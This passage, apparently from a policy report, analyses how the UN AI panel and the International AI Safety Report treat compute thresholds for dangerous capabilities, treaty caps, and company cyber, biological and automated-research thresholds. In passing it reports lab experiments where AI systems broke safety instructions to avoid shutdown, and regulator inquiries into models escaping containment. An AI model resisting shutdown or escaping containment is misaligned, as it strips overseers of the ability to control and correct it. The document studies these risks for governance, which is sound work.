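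The United States insisted on a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. AP (2026) reported that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that the appointments had gone to a vote.

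In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected to the draft, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Support looked weaker than in the earlier vote, but the two votes were on different questions. The November text was a Russian proposal to support the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The EU probably objected to the text or its sponsor rather than to the Panel, whose creation it had welcomed in February. In July, its delegation to the Dialogue had also called for a credible and independent scientific baseline, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals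 a widening US-China divide*. The episode shows how easily a scientific body can get caught up in diplomatic rivalry, even when nobody disputes its science.

The members had full discretion over the July report, which they say represents a "broad consensus", though "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They don't say how many members must agree for a consensus to be broad, or how they settle disputes. This hardly matters for a general statement about AI progress, but in a numerical range it could hide the dissent that a cautious government most needs to know about. If four of the 40 members believed that danger begins below 10^25 FLOP, the other 36 could publish a range that starts at 10^26 and still claim broad consensus. A state that tolerates a 10% risk would want to know that a tenth of the members put the starting point lower.

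The two bodies also overlap. Besides Bengio, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the UN panel, and the panel's report cites the Safety Report for several of its main points. The two are therefore not independent in the way that the lines of evidence on climate sensitivity were, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
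|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly until February 2029 |
| Who controls the text | The chair and writers | The members |
| What governments do | Nominees comment on a draft | Discuss the finished report and may set new tasks |
| Agreement claimed | Contributors may differ on some points | "Broad consensus" among members |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | AI outside the military domain |

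### Likelihood without a scale

Bengio and colleagues often use the word "likely" but don't give it a probability in either their summary or their chapter on capabilities. They write that the largest training runs have "likely" passed 10^26 FLOP and that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. The first claim rests on estimates of individual models, while the second is a forecast about the whole economy. Readers can't tell whether the writers are equally sure of both.

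Elsewhere the Safety Report states how many experts agree. One table lists tasks that "most experts agree" AI systems can perform, such as writing code for narrow, well-defined problems, and tasks that most agree they cannot, such as carrying out projects that last several days. The IPCC would also grade the evidence, but the Safety Report gives readers only some help in judging it. Each section on capabilities ends by naming gaps in the research, and the introduction warns that the evidence for some future risks consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

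For the years to 2030, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy countries:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable and need close human support | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
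| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants, but cannot robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many digital professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, under which chips doubled in computing power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

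They call all four scenarios plausible and say there is little expert consensus on which is most likely. The scenarios are useful for contingency planning, because a ministry can ask how it would cope with each. They can't be turned into a compute cap, because that requires probabilities, and a plausible scenario could have a 2% chance or a 40% chance. In the scenario where progress stalls, larger training runs might stop producing better models, and some dangerous capabilities might then not appear at any achievable amount of compute. An estimate of the compute at which dangerous capabilities begin should therefore leave some probability that they never appear.

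The weights matter because faster progress would probably make AI dangerous at smaller amounts of compute, as better algorithms do. Suppose a proposed cap carries a 1% risk of crossing the danger point if progress continues normally, but a 20% risk if it accelerates. A government that gives acceleration an 8% chance would put the overall risk at about 2.5%, while one that gives it a 20% chance would put it at 4.8%. If both tolerate a risk of up to 3%, only the first would accept the cap.

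The section that presents the OECD's scenarios also reports a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that the progress of 2018–2024 could soon be compressed into two years. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. Bengio and colleagues don't use these estimates to weight the scenarios. They had some reason not to, because the forecasters were asked about something different from what the OECD's fourth scenario describes. Still, without some such weights, a government has to guess how likely each scenario is.

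One of the Safety Report's median forecasts was also out of date within months of publication. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI a 50% chance by 2030 of solving 75% of the undergraduate-level problems on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In July 2026, four years ahead of that forecast, the Panel reported a leading score of 88% on a broader and mostly harder set of FrontierMath problems, up from 19% in January 2025. Skill at mathematics is not a dangerous capability in itself, but a panel that relied on the same kind of survey could, for the same reason, overestimate the capability level at which danger begins.

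### Loss of control

The two bodies differ most visibly on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The January 2025 edition of the Safety Report described wide disagreement among experts, some of whom thought loss of control implausible, some likely, and others only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. In the summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

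That sentence is close to a finding about compute. If no existing model can escape human control, that danger begins above the compute of the largest model so far, at least with the methods of late 2025. The writers give no confidence level for the sentence, despite their doubts about whether tests can detect dangerous capabilities.

The cap depends heavily on the missing confidence level. Under the illustrative distribution from earlier, a state that tolerates a 1% risk could set its cap at about 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP if experts were certain that no model up to Grok 4 was dangerous. If they were only 95% sure, the state would have to set its cap at about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 60 times lower.

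The UN panel's wording is more alarming than the Safety Report's. The panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision, "grows significantly" as people give them more autonomy, and that current oversight cannot manage this risk adequately. It cites laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. This is consistent with the Safety Report, since a risk can grow from a low level and a laboratory test can reveal a tendency in a system too weak to act on it. But governments could still cite the two reports on opposite sides of an argument, and neither gives a probability that would settle it.

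The Panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. Its July report does this best on economics. The members describe forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity growth that range from less than 1% in total over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold. They also cite a large survey of economists, AI researchers and others. The economists' median forecast for the United States was that AI would contribute about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if it advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement in the survey was about what would happen within a given scenario, not about which scenario would occur.

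The discussion of dangerous capabilities has no equivalent, probably because researchers have run fewer surveys of that kind for the Panel to assess. The economic example suggests that the Panel would report a distribution if it had one, and that people who agree about the pace of AI progress might still disagree about where danger begins.

The report does not define a scale of likelihood, so words such as "likely" and "may" have no fixed probability. Its closest equivalent to a confidence rating is a list of seven example areas in which the Panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The list includes the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological weapons, but not loss of control.

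### What they say about compute and thresholds

Both reports give reasons to doubt that training compute will remain a good guide to danger. Bengio and colleagues write that improvements increasingly come from refinement after the main training run and from "extra computational resources at the time of use". Models that work this way, called reasoning systems, go through intermediate steps before answering. In one experiment, the same model did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when researchers gave it more computing time per answer.

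A cap on training compute would not limit the compute used to answer each query. A model might be harmless at ordinary settings but dangerous when a government or wealthy company uses a thousand times as much compute per answer. An estimate of the training compute at which dangerous capabilities begin would therefore have to state how much compute the user is assumed to use per answer.

Bengio and colleagues also point out that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of tests. Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Some researchers have refined highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can't advance the frontier, because it needs a teacher that already has the ability. But once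 one developer has trained a dangerous model above the cap, others might copy some of its abilities into models below it, so a state could rely on the estimate only if no developer had already exceeded the cap.

The Safety Report's estimate of future compute savings needs correcting before anyone uses it in a negotiation. Bengio and colleagues say that if algorithms improve "at the upper bound of current estimates", models could match existing capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. The estimates they cite run from twofold to sixfold a year, with about threefold as the central figure. Over four years, twofold annual gains multiply to 16, threefold gains to 81 and sixfold gains to about 1,300. The range of 10 to 100 therefore matches the low and central estimates, and the upper bound is about 13 times the top of that range. A government that relied on the range would underestimate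 how fast a compute cap could become unsafe.

The other error is an inconsistency in the projected size of future training runs. The opening summary of the chapter's section on 2030 says that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by then, while the text that follows says roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues. Fivefold annual growth gives the first figure after three years and the second after five. Starting from Grok 4, they imply training runs of about 6 × 10^28 and 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP. Neither error affects the report's main conclusions. Many able reviewers read the draft, but a delegation with something to lose would probably have found both errors, which is one advantage of letting governments argue over every line.

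The UN panel's main point about thresholds is that companies set their own. Its members observe that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed internal limits, but that these limits "remain defined by the developers, without standardized evaluation or external verification". Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. In a foreword to the Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, complains of "limited quantitative benchmarks" for managing risk. Neither document proposes a level of compute that would replace the companies' limits.

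Both groups also say that the same technology can do different amounts of harm in different places. Bengio and colleagues write that risks "may manifest differently across countries and regions" because of differences in infrastructure and institutions. The UN panel adds that poorer countries are less able to withstand attacks and that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A country that could not contain an epidemic or restore a hacked power grid therefore has grounds to tolerate less risk than others.

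### What the military exclusion removes

Resolution 79/325 limits the Panel to "the non-military domain". The Panel's members read this as excluding autonomous weapons and the malicious military use of chemical and biological technologies. They can therefore assess whether a model helps a terrorist or a novice to make a pathogen, but not whether it helps a government's weapons programme.

The exclusion would leave part of the biological question open. Danger-onset compute may be different for models that help novices than for models that help trained scientists, who need less basic instruction but ask harder questions. A treaty covering both would need two estimates, and the Panel could supply only one. On the question the Panel can address, the July report is too general to support a numerical estimate. It says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered pathogens,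 but that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

The effect on cyber capabilities is harder to see, because the members do not say where civilian cybersecurity ends. Their two-page box on "dangerous cybercapabilities" draws largely on accounts by Anthropic and by engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. With access to Anthropic's Mythos model, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. On a test in which models must reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from about 23% to 83% in a year. The members treat these abilities as dual-use, meaning that they help both defenders and attackers.

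The UN panel differs from the Safety Report in how it describes attackers. Bengio and colleagues write that criminal groups and "state-associated attackers" are using AI in their operations, while the panel refers to "criminals and bad actors". The panel may have chosen its wording for brevity, but it also has good reason to be vague about governments, because the General Assembly appointed it and it has to avoid military subjects.

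A compute cap would have to cover military models, since a model trained by an army can escape control as easily as a civilian one. An estimate of danger-onset compute would still apply to them despite the Panel's military exclusion, because the relationship between compute and capability doesn't depend on who trains the model. But the exclusion limits the evidence the Panel can use and the capabilities it can choose. It also gives a government that dislikes a finding a procedural objection, like the one delegations had to the burning embers diagram in 2007. A delegation that wanted a high cap could, without disputing the science, ask the Panel to drop an awkward result about cyberattacks on the grounds that it is military.

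### An IPCC for AI

People were calling for an IPCC for AI before either body had reported. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed one in the Financial Times. A UN advisory body recommended an international scientific panel in 2024. The attraction is that governments would start from the same facts even where they disagree about policy.

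The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel resemble the IPCC, but they have no session in which governments approve the findings. At the IPCC, approval takes about a week and is not what makes the process slow, although speed is the usual reason given for omitting it. Both are certainly faster than the IPCC. The UN panel published its report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members, and the Safety Report covered research published up to about two months before its release. A finding on the amount of compute at which dangerous capabilities begin might fill two pages, and governments could approve it every year if they were willing to negotiate it.

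A more serious worry is that an IPCC for AI would be pressed to understate the risk. The United States dominates the field and has the most to lose from a low cap. By the Panel's figures, it has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. Its delegate told the General Assembly that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. At the Dialogue in Geneva, Brookings reports, the United States took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. If Washington joined an approval process, it could push to delete warnings about danger at small amounts of compute. If it stayed out, the finding would lack the approval of the state whose companies it would affect most.

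Pressure could also bias the estimate through the evidence, even if no government changed the text. A developer that found a dangerous ability in a fairly small model would have commercial reasons not to disclose it, so the published record could make small models look safer than they are. But companies also attract customers by advertising what their models can do, and Anthropic publicised Mythos's ability to find software flaws partly so that defenders could use it. Abilities with no commercial use, such as helping somebody make a pathogen, are the most likely to go unreported.

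There is also pressure in the opposite direction. According to the United Nations (2026) statement launching the UN panel's report, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, which is a statement about evidence. Ressa said that the risks were "too high", which is a judgement about how much risk to tolerate, and the Panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Her view may well be right, but a government that wanted to dismiss a low estimate of danger-onset compute could quote it as proof that the Panel had already made up its mind.

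There is no sign yet that governments have softened either report. The errors that favour high caps, such as the slow mathematics forecast and the understated gains in efficiency, look like ordinary caution and carelessness. This is only weakly reassuring, because neither body has yet published a number that would go against a government's interests. The IPCC's fight over country groups came only when a treaty was under negotiation.

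## Danger thresholds that governments and treaty drafts already use for AI

Governments have tried once to agree where severe risk from AI begins. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They said they planned to "identify thresholds" at which the most capable models would pose severe risks without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

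The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea joined, but China did not, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* pointed out.

The ministers named two abilities that could make a model's risks severe: helping non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. Like the UN panel's mandate, the wording on weapons leaves out governments' own programmes. The ministers didn't mention training compute or say how probable or large a harm must be to count as severe.

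### What experts told the OECD

The OECD was already consulting on the question. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, describe an expert survey and a public consultation that ran between July and October 2024. They invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part, and asked how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Some of the average scores were:

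| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Training compute alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Countries should harmonise thresholds | 1.14 |
| Some thresholds should rest on capabilities | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should pick out models for closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
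| Some thresholds should rest on training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The statement about basing some thresholds on training compute divided the experts most. Respondents from companies leaned slightly against using compute even to pick out models for scrutiny (−0.17), while the others leaned clearly in favour (0.79). The gap is unsurprising, since companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny. The company average may come from only 12 people, a number consistent with the published averages. Of the 45 participants in the public consultation, 25 called compute an imperfect guide to risk, 26 wanted to combine it with other thresholds, and three thought it sufficient by itself.

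The survey showed governments what kind of threshold experts would accept and who experts thought should set it. It did not establish where danger begins, because it measured agreement with statements and did not collect estimates. Schuett and colleagues also concede that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

Governments had some of these results before the Paris summit. The OECD's secretariat presented preliminary findings to an expert group in November 2024, according to an OECD summary (2025). The full paper came out six months after the summit.

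### Paris and afterwards

The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, organised a side event on thresholds in Paris. OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* links the event to the Seoul undertaking. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants from the nuclear and aviation industries joined AI developers and researchers. American aviation regulators allow a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. Several participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for AI, because the systems keep changing and there is little record of past accidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds. The event ended with a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

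The official statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) contained no threshold and no plan for developing one. It only "note[s]" the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits. The four governments that refused to "welcome" the IPCC's 1.5°C report at Katowice had insisted on the same verb. According to MLex, an early draft of the summit statement had committed countries to "a clear monitoring of the progress" on those commitments. The draft of 30 January, published in Transformer's *Leaked*, already had the weaker wording. *Leaked* also criticises the draft because the Seoul work on thresholds was "entirely absent".

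China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Of the 27 countries at Seoul, 21 signed it. EPC's *The Paris Summit* reports that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN. The French organisers also had different priorities, and Transformer quotes the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, dismissing catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Governments never got as far as arguing about where to set a threshold, so a change of priorities probably did more to end the undertaking than any dispute over one.

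Interest has since revived, but among fewer governments. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the EU asked the UN to consider a body that could convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, The Tribune reports. The United States and China did not sign. In November, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Bahrain, Finland and Norway joined ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in a declaration on AI safety. Only Canada, France and the Netherlands had been at Seoul. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The declaration's text, published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation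 can manage all the risks alone. Somebody will have to decide which failures are serious enough to require a shutdown.

### Compute numbers in laws and treaty drafts

While ministers put off the question, legislators and treaty drafters chose numbers of their own:

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Consequence above it | What the number marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (since rescinded) | 10^26 | Reports to the government | A size above any model then known |
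| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Extra safety duties | The most advanced models of its day |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Published safety plans and incident reports | The same size as in the US order |
| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2025 | 10^24 | A ban | A level below the expected danger, as a margin |

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Lawmakers therefore meant the threshold to identify frontier models, and few known models exceeded it in mid-2024. The developer of a model above the threshold must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms to health, safety or society. It may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold.

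The US order told companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. This is the clearest case of officials adjusting a threshold for the kind of danger. California's lawmakers adopted the 10^26 figure and count compute used to refine the model later as well as the first training run. They separately defined catastrophic risk as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in one incident. The law does not connect 10^26 FLOP with the probability of such an incident. Schuett and colleagues cite criticism that compute thresholds in general lack an evidence-based justification.

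None of these laws forbids training a large model, so a threshold set too low means some extra paperwork and testing for developers, whereas a treaty cap set too low would forbid useful models. Of the four, only the MIRI draft bases its number on a view of where danger begins, and its number differs most from the legal thresholds. A developer that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would stay below the EU's presumption threshold but use five times the treaty's limit.

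How long the draft treaty's cap would stay below the danger point depends on where danger begins. Suppose the compute needed to reach dangerous capabilities falls by a factor of two to six each year. If danger now begins just above the size of Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 would stay below the danger point for 3.5 to 9 years. If danger begins at 10^25, it would do so for 1.3 to 3.3 years. Anyone deciding when to revise the cap therefore needs to know the drafters' estimate of where danger begins.

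### How the EU can revise its number

The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. This process is much easier than amending a treaty and clearer than the one the IAEA had for its provisional figures.

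The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change the threshold, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. The Commission would have to raise it towards 5 × 10^26 FLOP to keep marking the largest models, but lower it to keep covering models as capable as those above the threshold in 2024. After two years of progress at the rates Bengio and colleagues cite, a model trained with between 3 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP could match a 2024 model trained with 10^25. The two approaches therefore give thresholds at least 200 times apart. Two parties to a compute treaty could agree to "keep the cap up to date" but disagree on whether that means raising or lowering it.

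The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the stricter duties, but the Commission decides whether to apply them. This power is a useful safeguard against small models with unexpected abilities, which a compute threshold would miss.

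According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026. They have since contributed questions to requests for information that regulators sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment. At their November meeting they planned work on testing, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, but the compute threshold was not listed.

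### Company thresholds and a common measure

At Seoul, companies also committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. By late 2025, nine of the twelve published company policies that the research group METR compared had thresholds based on capabilities. The companies chose the wording and often ran the tests themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to turn the promises of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into minimum thresholds that outsiders could check, while leaving companies free to be stricter.

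In April 2026, OpenAI judged that its GPT-5.5 model had reached its "High" threshold for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a cyberattack test, but Anthropic had never set a cyber threshold. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a possible danger and said the exact threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category in the February 2026 version without setting a threshold. A company can still take precautions without a threshold, but outsiders can't tell in advance when it will.

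For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues propose to compare thresholds by expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that one succeeds and h is the harm done by a success. They estimate the harm that AI adds, sum it over the types of attack, and multiply by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. Their figures for attacks that take over a large company's network show the method. Without AI, 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each, do $100 billion of harm. A model like Mythos Preview adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed, and so $12 billion.

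Over ten types of attack, the model adds about $68 billion a year to a starting total of $500 billion. The result depends strongly on who can use it:

| Release of a model like Mythos Preview | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $136 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the company's servers | $68 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39 billion |
| Only vetted customers can use it | $0.3 billion |
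| Only the company can use it | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. To bring the damage below that threshold, a company would have to cut the public's effective access to about 1.5% of what an unrestricted service provides. They admit that the comparison is loose, because the law's threshold applies to a single incident and their total covers a year.

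The dollar figures are best read as illustrative because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, and the starting total has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For network takeovers, they use a success rate of 60% but acknowledge that multiplying the chances of each step in the attack gives 8%. They also count only the attempts that AI adds. If existing attackers used the model too and also succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm from network takeovers would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders, which would lower the estimate.

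Expected harm is also an awkward measure for a treaty meant to prevent catastrophes, because about 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing. Attacks on critical infrastructure and national-scale intrusions add only about $10 million, since the model assumes that AI helps little with them.

### The provisional cyber floor

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, not on the dollar figures. The UK's AI Security Institute has run this test on successive models. A model would cross the threshold when it can sometimes complete the whole attack within 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process. No model released before 2026 had done so, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Higher thresholds would cover models that find unknown software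 flaws unaided and models that break into well-defended targets.

The test is a good choice, because outsiders can repeat it and a first complete attack is easier to recognise than a particular score. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the outcome, the rule for applying it requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the specified interval, a single success meets this requirement, however many attempts fail. A model with a true success rate of 5% would cross the threshold in about 40% of ten-run tests, so two honest testers could easily disagree. Requiring a lower end above 1% or 5%, say, would fix this, but the choice of that number would also have to be defended.

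Models did up to 59% better with a budget of 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and their performance was still rising, so a model that fails at the set budget might succeed with a larger one. Anterola and colleagues therefore make the token budget part of the threshold.

### Why there is no biological floor yet

The companies' wording is most alike on biological weapons. All three have a threshold for models that give substantial help to people with limited skills or resources, but Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model has crossed its threshold.

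Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Today's models help mostly with information, while several stages depend on materials and practical skill. If an attacker already had a 50% chance of planning correctly, perfect advice on planning could at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. An attacker who can try several routes through a stage is more likely to pass it, since two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance together. Laboratory automation may also be making the practical stages easier.

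They found the evidence too thin to set a threshold. Cyberattacks leave breach reports and insurance claims, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks from which to estimate N, P or h. No existing test combines coverage of the whole process, enough difficulty to separate models, and checks by several organisations. The nearest are Anthropic's trials with experts. The experts' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with help from one model and 1.97 times as high with a later one, just short of the company's warning level of 2. That model's successor seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

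Anterola and colleagues outline a threshold that experts could complete later. Biosecurity specialists would estimate, as ranges, how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulated scenarios. The threshold would be crossed if the increase came from the practical stages and exceeded a chosen level, such as twofold, at the 90th percentile of the scenarios. This means acting when there is at least a 10% chance that the increase is that large. The choice of percentile depends on how much risk a government will tolerate, and a cautious one might prefer the 99th.

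### A speed limit for automated research

The third area is AI that does AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. The paper's method cannot estimate expected harm here because nothing comparable has happened. Anterola and colleagues instead propose a threshold based on the rate of progress, which a model crosses if AI improves at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months.

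They derived this from the companies' policies. Anthropic's threshold is twice the usual rate of progress, which gives 12 extra months of progress over a year. OpenAI's is five times the usual rate for "several months". If that means three, it also gives 12 extra months of progress, four for each calendar month. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which is compatible with either threshold.

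Anterola and colleagues measure progress with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points a year between early 2024 and early 2025. From November 2025 to April 2026 they gained 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier rate but below the threshold. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, and the researchers read them off a chart, so they are approximate.

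This threshold would miss some large accelerations. Progress at four times the trend for a whole year would never trigger it, even though that would produce 36 extra months of progress, three times as much as Anthropic's wording requires. A limit on the extra progress accumulated over any period up to a year would catch both cases. The measure also registers an acceleration only after better models exist, and it can't show whether AI or additional computing power caused it.

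Outsiders could already check the cyber and research thresholds, at least in part, but nobody has the authority to enforce them across companies. California, for instance, can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety plan, but not for failing to meet a shared minimum. None of the three thresholds refers to training compute, so a treaty that used them to set a compute cap would still need an estimate of how much compute it takes to cross each one.

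## What a calibrated finding on compute would look like

None of the compute numbers in existing laws and treaty drafts comes with a probability that danger begins below it. A panel's finding would have to supply one. The specimen here uses the illustrative distribution from the opening section, with a median of 10^27 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, so its numbers are invented:

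> With the methods leading developers used on 30 June 2026, the least training compute that could produce a model able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help was likely between 3.7 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP (low confidence). The median estimate was 10^27. There was a 10% chance that 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been enough, and a 1% chance that 3.2 × 10^23 would. "Able" means succeeding in at least one attempt in ten, with ordinary hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The compute includes all training of the model and of any model whose outputs it learned from. These figures are intended for use only until 30 June 2027.

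The specimen's date was chosen to show what a panel might have published before OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical", the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks.

### Why each clause is there

The capability clause follows the first half of OpenAI's Critical level. As Anterola and colleagues quote it, that half covers models that can develop attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no equivalent level. A panel would have to replace "many" and "hardened" with a fixed set of practice networks. Otherwise, two testers could disagree about whether the same model meets the clause.

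*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) defines danger more broadly, to include any model that could substantially help build a more dangerous one. That ability probably appears at less compute, so it would call for a lower cap. A treaty that covers several capabilities needs a finding on each, and the risks add up. If three independent capabilities each have a 1% chance of beginning below a cap, the chance that at least one does is about 3%.

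The finding uses the word "least" because developers get different results from the same compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A treaty therefore has to allow for what the most skilful developer, rather than the average one, could achieve with a given amount of compute.

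The reliability required can change the compute estimate a lot. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems of 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take about 25 minutes. The length of task that systems could manage had been doubling every seven months, so closing that gap would take about 16 months at the same pace. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold each year, 16 months of progress is equivalent to about 35 times more compute with methods held fixed. This figure is rough and comes from software engineering, not hacking, but it is as large as the specimen's standard deviation.

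An attacker can usually try again, so the specimen sets the threshold at one success in ten attempts. A model with that success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, unless early failures alert the defenders. Testers also need few attempts to check the rate. If a model fails thirty times in a row, they can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is below 10%.

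The finding has to specify the methods as well as the date, because refinement can add so much to a model's capabilities. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some tests. For the same reason, the finding limits computing power at the time of use to 100 million tokens, a figure borrowed from the UK's test of a simulated network attack.

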